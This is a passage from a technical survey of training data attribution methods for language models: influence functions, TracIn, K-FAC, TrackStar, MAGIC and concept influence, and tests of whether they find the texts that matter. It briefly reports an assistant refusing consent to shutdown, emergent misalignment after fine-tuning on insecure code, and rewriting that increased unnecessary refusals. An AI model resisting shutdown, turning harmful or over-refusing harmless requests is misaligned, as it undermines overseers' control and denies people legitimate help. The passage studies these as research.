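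Koh and Liang identify two factors that a similarity search misses. Examples with a high loss have larger gradients, so outliers can change the parameters a lot. An example also has more effect if it moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly, which $H^{-1}$ measures. In a model that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, they found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

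Influence can also expose a fault in the data that feature importance would miss. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, but they deliberately removed 20 who had not been readmitted. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The model's weight for being a child didn't stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But for a misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.

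Koh and Liang also compared the scores with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The correlation was still 0.86 for a small neural network that had not been trained to a minimum of the loss, but that network had only 2,616 parameters, and retraining started from the trained parameters.

### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The main obstacle for larger models is the size of the Hessian. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using repeated multiplications to approximate $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)$ once per query. They then compared the result with each training gradient. But according to Grosse and colleagues, the approximation can take thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation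 as a gradient.

The simplest alternative is gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient. This assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, and the scores can be misleading when it doesn't. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. One example has the gradient (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the query has (1, 1). Gradient similarity scores both examples 1. With the inverse Hessian included, the scores are 0.1 and 10.

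Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, give gradient similarity a different justification. When training takes a step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$, and the query's loss falls by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,\theta)$. Their method, TracIn, adds up these reductions. Since nobody can store the model after every step, the practical version uses $k$ checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

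$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i)$$

Examples with positive scores are called "proponents" and those with negative scores are called "opponents". The idealised version trains on one example at a time and measures the query's loss before and after each step, so the scores of all training examples add up exactly to the fall in that loss over the whole run.

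TracIn therefore measures something different from leave-one-out retraining, and Garima and colleagues argue that its measure is sometimes the better one. If a training set contains ten copies of a text, removing one may change nothing, so leave-one-out would score every copy near zero even though together they taught the model the answer. TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it. It doesn't account for later training, which can undo or amplify a step's effect.

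The choice of checkpoints also affects how accurate the estimates are. On a small digit classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink once the loss levels off. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

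### K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar

K-FAC keeps the curvature but assumes that it has a simple structure. Consider a layer that turns $M$ inputs into $P$ outputs and so has $MP$ weights. For one token, the gradient of these weights is the product of two much smaller lists: the layer's $M$ inputs and the gradient at its $P$ outputs. K-FAC assumes that different layers don't interact, and that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients. The layer's part of the curvature then splits into two factors:

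$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S$$

Here $A$ is an $M\times M$ matrix of average products between inputs, $S$ is a $P\times P$ matrix of average products between output gradients, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each. The two factors only have to be inverted once, and every query can reuse the inverses.

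EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each one directly from gradients. This requires another pass over the data used to estimate the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC did not clearly improve their results, so they used plain K-FAC.

Both methods replace the Hessian with the related Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Without these changes, the inverse may not exist, because a network's loss has flat and even downward-curving directions. Grosse and colleagues explain that, with these changes, the formula approximates a small adjustment of the finished model rather than retraining from scratch. The adjustment fits the added example while keeping the model's parameters and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. They do not expect such scores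 to capture large reorganisations that an example may have triggered during training.

TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This gives a much shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. TrackStar then estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together, and scales every gradient to length one so that a few examples with huge gradients can't dominate the rankings. Because the compressed gradients are small enough to store, the method could score all of C4 for each query without first filtering it by keyword. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and the dataset.

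### Following the training run

All the curvature methods so far look only at the finished model. Another group works out how the effect of one training step passes through the later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the basic formula. If training had left example $z$ out of step $s$ of $T$, the query's final loss would have risen by about

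$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta_tH_t\big)\right]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$$

The last factor is the push the example gave when training used it. The product in the middle shows how much of that push remains after later steps, where $H_t$ is the curvature at step $t$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step shrinks the effect by 10%, so 12% is left after 20 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 98% is left. The formula can therefore account for when the model saw an example, which an ordinary influence function does not.

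Multiplying by a curvature matrix for every training step takes too much computation for long runs. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides training into a few segments. Within each segment, it assumes that gradients and curvature are independent and keep the same statistics, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025). It can then replace the long product of matrices with one average per segment. SOURCE doesn't need training to have reached a minimum, and it can reflect changes in the learning rate.

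*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the final loss on the query with respect to the weight of each training example. It works backwards through the recorded training run, from the last step to the first, and one pass gives a score for every example. The raw derivative follows Koh and Liang's sign convention, so a negative value means the example lowered the query's loss.

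Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. No method can predict that random part from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix both and ask instead how this particular model would have turned out with different data. To test their method, MAGIC, they deleted random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, and retrained it each time. MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the real ones, while the earlier methods they tried did no better than chance.

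An exact derivative still gives a straight-line prediction. In the example with three numbers, MAGIC would also predict a shift of −1 for removing the 6 if training had run to the minimum. MAGIC works well when removals are small relative to the dataset and training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures aren't smooth and need modification first. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that the scores' validity depends on the training recipe.

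Computation is the other limit. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one derivative predicts the effect of removing any subset of the training data, but only for one query. A thousand queries need a thousand backward passes through training. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison because both scale poorly to many queries.

The formula must also match the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Most earlier methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it raised the rank correlation with the effects of real removals from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. The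 remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest.

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The loss curves equally in every direction | One gradient per training example |
| TracIn | A few checkpoints represent the run, and later steps don't alter an example's effect | One gradient per example at every checkpoint |
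| K-FAC | Layers are independent, as are a layer's inputs and output gradients | A data pass to estimate curvature, plus one gradient per example |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's directions are right, though its curvature values may not be | One more pass to estimate curvature |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients keep the relevant similarities | A data pass for curvature, plus storage for the compressed gradients |
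| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature are steady within a segment | Curvature estimates for every segment |
| MAGIC | Training is smooth and exactly repeatable | A backward pass through the whole run for every query |

### Influence in large language models

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used EK-FAC to study language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Their queries were prompts with completions, many from conversations with an AI assistant, and the training examples were passages of 512 tokens.

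EK-FAC made the query's side of the formula quick to compute, but the researchers still needed a gradient for each training passage. Computing these for the whole training corpus would take as much work as training the model, and a simple approach would repeat that for every query. They tried two ways to reduce this computation. The first used a variant of BM25 to select the top 10,000 passages and scored only those. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. This filter therefore hides the cases where the model generalises between texts with few words in common. The second compressed the query vectors until hundreds fitted in memory, then compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This let the researchers scan at least 10 million passages, still only a fraction of the corpus.

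The most influential training passages changed with the size of the model. In one query, the assistant did not consent to being shut down and wrote that it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top passages only shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

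Grosse and colleagues found that no single passage had much influence on a completion. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding another copy of the passage multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a passage above 1. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They concluded that typical outputs drew on many passages rather than copying a few. A list of the ten most influential passages therefore shows only a small part of what shaped an answer.

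Influence scores can also be split by layer, because K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers separately, and by token, because a passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens. On average, influence was spread roughly evenly over the layers. The middle layers were associated with the most abstract connections, and the lowest and highest layers with connections closer to the wording.

Unexpectedly, a passage had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. A training text that names George Washington before mentioning the first president would thus have little influence when the prompt mentions the first president and the completion names Washington.

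These results concern the models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They show which texts helped make a response possible, but not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another. Grosse and colleagues left the attention layers out of their analysis, and the models they studied were smaller than the one that wrote the assistant's responses.

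### Tracing a concept instead of an output

The loss on a query covers everything about its text, including the topic and the exact words. Someone who wants to know where a model learned to flatter users may instead find training texts that happen to share a sentence structure with one flattering reply. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with a measure of the concept itself. They start from a direction $v$ in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes for a text. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing activations for texts with and without a trait. The dot product $f_v(q)=v\cdot a(q)$ then measures how strongly the query's activations $a(q)$ express the trait, and the influence of a training example is

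$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

With the minus sign, a positive score means giving the example more weight would strengthen the trait. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without it.

Researchers tested concept influence on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They mixed harmful and harmless examples in equal parts, removed the most influential ones and retrained the model. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and the trait "evil", removing examples by concept influence worked best on all four datasets.

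Concept influence takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, at 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples against 1,161. Much faster versions leave out the curvature and most of the gradient calculation. One compares how strongly the training answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt express the trait, which took 142 seconds. Another measures only the training answer, which took 57 seconds, but it can flag texts the model would have written anyway and has little to learn from. These shortcuts often did about as well as ordinary influence functions, but they are closer to searching for texts that express a trait than to estimating the effect of removing them. All the concept methods require the user to know in advance which concept to look for.

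### Scoring tokens instead of documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that the evidence in a document is often confined to a few tokens. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. Standard methods average the gradient over a whole document, so the many irrelevant tokens outweigh the few that state the fact.

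The usual loss makes this worse. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the standard loss is $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and show that

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{standard}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key token with probability 0.99, the standard gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. The token from which the model learned the fact then barely affects the document's score.

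Yu and colleagues computed gradients with the log-odds loss and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with gradient similarity, 50 documents taught each fact and other documents imitated the wording of the queries. The standard method found 1% of the right documents. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, changing only the loss raised it to 35%, and the two changes together found all of them. Across methods and settings, the gains were 35 to 72 percentage points.

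The new score is harder to interpret as the effect of removing a training example, because the model was trained with the standard loss. Still, on a separate benchmark where Yu and colleagues did retrain the model, the log-odds loss improved the results of three methods. One likely reason is that the key tokens had large gradients early in training, before the model knew the fact, but no longer do in the finished model. Keeping only the top tokens seems best suited to facts and could miss influences such as style, which many tokens share. Grosse and colleagues had also pointed out that a token's score isn't the effect of deleting that token, because its gradient depends on the surrounding text too.

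### Reversing the direction

The influence formula gives the same number if the query and the training example are swapped. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use a related idea. They take a text the model has written and train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then measure the loss of every training text under both copies and give the highest scores to the texts whose loss differs most.

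Scoring training texts this way needs only their losses, which take less computation to obtain than gradients, but every new query needs two new copies of the model and another pass through the training data. The scores are absolute values, so they don't show whether a text made the output more or less likely. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on books. In a retraining check with four outputs from the model trained on books, removing the texts the method selected raised the loss more than removing those BM25 or TrackStar selected.

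### Software

Researchers can now use existing libraries instead of writing these methods from scratch. Kronfluence provides K-FAC and EK-FAC, while LogIX and Bergson can store compressed gradients for reuse. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson for their comparison. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a library that covers TracIn, K-FAC, EK-FAC and the AdamW method, and can collect gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code.

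Much of the library's speed comes from choosing how to represent each gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 16.8 million entries. It can also be computed from the layer's inputs and output gradients, which have only about 4.2 million entries for a text of 512 tokens. Above 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. The library estimates the resources each option needs for every layer and operation, then picks the one that needs less. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs. Each test scored only 512 training sequences, so computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus still requires a lot of computation.

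## Do influence scores find the training text that matters?

The obvious way to check influence scores is to delete highly scored examples, retrain the model and see whether its prediction changes. Han and colleagues ran this check on BERT in 2020. They trained its last four layers on 10,000 examples, once for sentiment and once for natural language inference with the labels entailment and non-entailment. For each test input, they ranked the training examples by influence, deleted 10% of them and retrained, repeating this with five random seeds.

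| Deleted examples | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most positively influential | −6.0 points | −11.6 points |
| Most negatively influential | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random | −1.7 | +0.1 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported a prediction reduced the model's confidence in it much more than random deletion did. Deleting examples from the other end of the ranking had a smaller effect, but in the expected direction. Han and colleagues concluded that influence functions are reliable for BERT on both tasks. However, the check deletes 1,000 examples at once, while someone reading an explanation sees perhaps the top five, and those could be the wrong five even if the scores are right on average over the thousand.

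### Agreement with word scores

Han and colleagues also compared influence with gradient times input. In sentiment analysis, the two agreed. Training examples that contained the test sentence's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence on the prediction. Deleting that word from the test sentence also changed the list of influential examples more than deleting other words did. After that deletion, 65% of the top 0.1% of examples stayed the same, compared with 84% after deleting a word with a middling score.

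In NLI, the two methods disagreed. Deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list of influential training examples most, leaving only 33% of the top 0.1%, while deleting the word that counted most in favour left 46%. One would expect the reverse, because removing evidence against a prediction shouldn't change it. Han and colleagues suggest that influence functions may suit NLI better, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong.

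The case for influence functions is stronger in the example of the manager and the secretary. One of the most supportive training examples had the same sentence, "Because you're having fun", as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". A few of the top examples reversed the order of phrases, as the test pair does, but in all of them the premise and hypothesis shared words. This suggests that the model got the right answer by matching words rather than understanding the passive.

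### Measuring reliance on word overlap

To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the training examples:

$$o_i\approx a\,s_i^2+b\,s_i+c$$

Here $s_i$ is the influence of training example $i$, in standard deviations from the average, and $o_i$ is the overlap between its premise and hypothesis. If a model relies on overlap, high-overlap examples should have strong influence in both directions, because those labelled entailment support the shortcut and those labelled non-entailment oppose it. The curve is then U-shaped and $a$ is positive. If overlap runs from 0 to 1 and $a$ is 0.0033, the squared term adds 0.33 to the expected overlap of an example ten standard deviations from the average.

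The average value of $a$ was about 0.0033 on HANS and 0.00065 on 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, so the model seemed to use overlap less on natural text. When the researchers added "not" to the hypotheses of HANS pairs, the value for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and the value for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003, as if the two cues were competing.

On HANS, $a$ was almost the same whether the model predicted entailment or non-entailment, so the measure can't explain why the model's answers differed between pairs. Han and colleagues took the result to mean that the model detects overlap even when it answers "non-entailment". They warn that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. If high-overlap pairs also tended to be short, for example, the model might be responding to their length.

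### Highlighting words in the training examples

A reader shown an influential training example still has to guess what made it influential. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed highlighting the responsible words. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the words of the training example. For example, suppose a classifier of toxic tweets is tested on "yo! that's sick" and an influential training example is "shut up!". If the method highlights the exclamation mark in "shut up!", the classifier may have learned to associate punctuation with toxicity.

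The researchers tested this on film reviews that contained a numerical rating. Replacing each rating $r$ with $10-r$ flipped 34% of the classifier's predictions, which showed that it used the ratings. They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words that each method returned. This happened for 64% of reviews with ordinary gradient scores on the review itself, 78% with a more refined gradient method, and 98% when they chose training examples by influence and then highlighted words in those examples.

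But choosing the examples by similarity worked just as well. With a simple word-based classifier to pick out the telling words, similarity reached 99%. For word overlap on HANS, the detection rate was 72% to 81% with examples chosen by similarity and 38% to 40% with examples chosen by influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed gradients only for BERT's last layer to save time, which may have put influence at a disadvantage.

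Every input in both tests contained the cue. The researchers say building such a set is the hardest part of using their method. They recommend confirming any suspected cue by editing inputs, as they did with the ratings, and this provides the evidence that Han's curve can't provide.

### What the scores estimate

The theoretical objection is that the derivation of influence functions assumes a loss with a single minimum and a model trained until it gets there. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence scores and real retraining into five parts:

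- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the finished model, and influence functions describe only the neighbourhood of the finished model.
- Damping, the constant added to the curvature, keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones.
- Developers usually stop training early, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and not from the missing example.
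- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software only approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix.

They measured these parts on models for images, tables and text, and the first three accounted for most of the difference. In a small language model, early stopping mattered most. For five image networks, the correlation between the scores and the real effects of deleting single examples and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, so the scores did not reliably predict those effects. For logistic regression, which meets the assumptions behind the scores, they closely matched retraining.

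Bae and colleagues argue that the scores are accurate estimates of something else, the small adjustment of the finished model that Grosse and colleagues later described. Its name is the proximal Bregman response. To remove example $z$ from a finished model with parameters $\theta^s$, one looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1N\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

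The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data, since $D_i$ is zero when the output for example $i$ stays the same. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The correlation between this response and the influence scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 in the same five networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents this reformulation as a classical fix for the original method's poor performance.

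The reply is convincing for uses such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't require knowing exactly what retraining would do. It doesn't help someone who claims that a model would have answered differently if a text had never been in the training data, because that is a claim about retraining.

Retraining itself has two further problems. First, Sindlinger and colleagues note that its result is sensitive to randomness in training, so differences between runs may hide the effect of one example. Researchers can average over several runs, as Han's team did, or fix the random choices, as MAGIC does. Second, examples act in groups, so the effects of single deletions may not add up to the effect of deleting them all, as with duplicate texts. Testing whole groups helps, but Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rises sharply as more examples are deleted.

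Methods that follow the training run do not assume that training reached a minimum, but they also rely on a linear approximation. Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of the resulting error that requires no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual size of the errors was 0.83 to 0.89, so users can at least use it to identify which scores to distrust.

### Removing a grammar pattern or a fact

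Even an accurate score doesn't show why an example matters. A text about Paris may influence an answer about Paris because it states the relevant fact, or merely because its style is similar. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by controlling what the model could learn from.

The researchers removed every sentence they could find that contained a target property, such as a grammar pattern. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences probably taught the first model to answer these items, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly. The models followed the design of GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

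They tested four grammar patterns:

- **Existential "there"** allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- **Reflexives** must match the noun, as in "The boy hurt himself" and not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Wh-islands** limit how questions can rearrange words, so "Which girls ran?" is fine but "Which ran girls?" isn't.
- **Negative polarity items** are words such as "anymore", which fit in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore".

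Filtering mostly worked for grammar. In the largest model, accuracy on negative polarity items fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The exception was existential "there", which the models still learned well, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

To focus on the pattern and not the topic, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version, $s^-$, from its influence on the right one, $s^+$:

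$$\Delta\mathcal I(z)=\mathcal I(z,s^+)-\mathcal I(z,s^-)$$

They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target property. The table gives the best result from gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC alongside the result from BM25, which uses only shared words.

| Target | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Wh-islands | Up to 51% | About the same |
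| Negative polarity items | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammar patterns and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

The subtraction strongly affects BM25's results. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ by one word, so BM25 searches only for "himself", which probably explains its perfect score. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 searches only for "France" and ranks sentences that mention France but not Paris as highly as those that mention both. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked sentences using only the correct version.

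A user explaining an ordinary output usually has no wrong version to subtract. For existential "there", wh-islands and facts, the influence rankings were similar without the subtraction. For reflexives and negative polarity items, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the pattern.

### What the other retrieved texts were

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the full grammar pattern still contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun, which could plausibly help a model choose "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test by Dai and colleagues (2026) that supports this idea. Dai's team used 15 grammar patterns and found that removing influential sentences their filters had not matched reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences. So at least some of the sentences that look like misses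 do affect what the model learns.

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one part if that part was fairly rare. Accuracy on 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supports fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, so it must also have got roughly 160 right that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, without "Warsaw", the model may be more likely to pick "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But each model was trained only once, so some of the 261 losses may be due to chance.

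For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences found by K-FAC mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."), and most of these contained a correct name. The researchers blame scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. Other sentences expressed the right kind of relation, such as "capital of", but with the wrong country or none.

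A sentence that only mentions Paris may still make "Paris" a more likely answer, so a high influence score for it isn't necessarily an error. But the sentence doesn't show where the model learned that Paris is the capital of France.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Tyler Chang and colleagues, measured this difference on a model with 8 billion parameters. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched the whole training corpus for passages that supported the correct answer. BM25's top ten results included a passage that stated the fact in 84.5% of cases, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

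The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The average gain was 2.1 percentage points for passages retrieved by TrackStar and 0.8 for those retrieved by BM25. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact added 0.5 points, while training on those TrackStar retrieved added 0.9.

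The passage that most raises the answer's probability is therefore not always one that states the answer. But the extra step favours TrackStar, which also ranks passages by gradients at the end of training. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, another step on that passage may have little effect, and this test would miss its contribution.

Some of TrackStar's passages suggest how a model guesses. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The name alone may have pointed to Ethiopia. Other passages were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the relevant fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, but still not always.

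Results also depend on the number of sentences searched. TRAK, an earlier method that compares compressed gradients, seemed to work when it had to find the right sentences among 300 decoys. When Chang's team used TRAK to search all 19.6 million sentences, its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first, fell from 0.401 to 0.001.

Influence methods also do worse when many documents repeat the same fact. In experiments with invented facts, Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. The share of correct documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 still did well because the invented names were easy to match, but it would lose that advantage if the evidence used different words.

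Different methods can also give very different explanations of the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Rankings agreed moderately among methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, but rankings from gradient methods agreed little with those from methods based on internal vectors, text embeddings or shared words.

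### Facts and reasoning

Influence scores can be informative even when no passage contains the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, including arithmetic and finding the slope of a line.

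The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to a factual question 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Instead, they often showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code for calculating a slope. In three of four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence answers to others of the same type. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

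Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents and don't just retrieve answers. This fits the evidence, but two slope questions share wording and layout as well as a procedure, and either the shared text or the shared procedure could produce similar influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues criticise earlier work on pretraining for similarly failing to isolate the property of interest.

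Evidence that the scores reflect what happened in pretraining is also limited. Ruis and colleagues checked them by deleting influential examples from a *fine-tuning* dataset. This reduced accuracy more than deleting examples at random or by gradient similarity, but nobody retrained the models on the pretraining documents. The 5 million documents were only a sample, so more influential ones may have been missing.

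### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

Deleting training documents can have a large effect when a few of them contain most of the evidence. In a test on factual questions, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the usual loss, the largest deletion lowered accuracy by 30% for EK-FAC and 8% for TRAK. Computing the gradients with log-odds increased TRAK's drop to 40%, and combining log-odds with the top-token scoring increased EK-FAC's to 46%. A method can therefore miss important texts because of a fixable choice in how it calculates the scores.

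Broad habits seem harder to change this way. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four language models acknowledge that a question has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour and selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking. One example ranked as helpful paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional.

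Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes the behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Changing the weights by other amounts didn't produce a clear trend either, even though the researchers kept the order of the training data fixed to reduce random variation. They cite two earlier studies in which influential examples had little advantage over random ones in similar tests.

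Rewriting the answers worked much better. When Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with refusals, the models declined unanswerable questions more often. Using direct answers instead had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

This suggests that influence functions can find useful examples to edit, but it doesn't make the original prediction correct, because a new answer teaches the model something different. Many of the selected questions were unanswerable, including some that the original response had answered confidently. Choosing examples by how strongly the model represented them as unanswerable worked about as well as influence functions for discouraging refusals, but much less well for encouraging them. Many of those examples already had an appropriate refusal, so there was little to rewrite.

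The contrast with the removal experiments by Yu and colleagues may come from how widely the evidence is spread across the training data. If thousands of examples encourage a model to answer every question, deleting 2.5% of the data may leave many others that encourage the same behaviour. Kowal and colleagues did reduce harmful behaviour by deleting influential examples, but half of their fine-tuning data was harmful.

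Rewriting can also change more than intended. When Luo and colleagues used rewriting to make a 7-billion-parameter model refuse dangerous requests, its score on one set of harmful prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples left the score at about 0.80. But the model's score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

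## How does a simpler model explain a complex one, and when can it be trusted?

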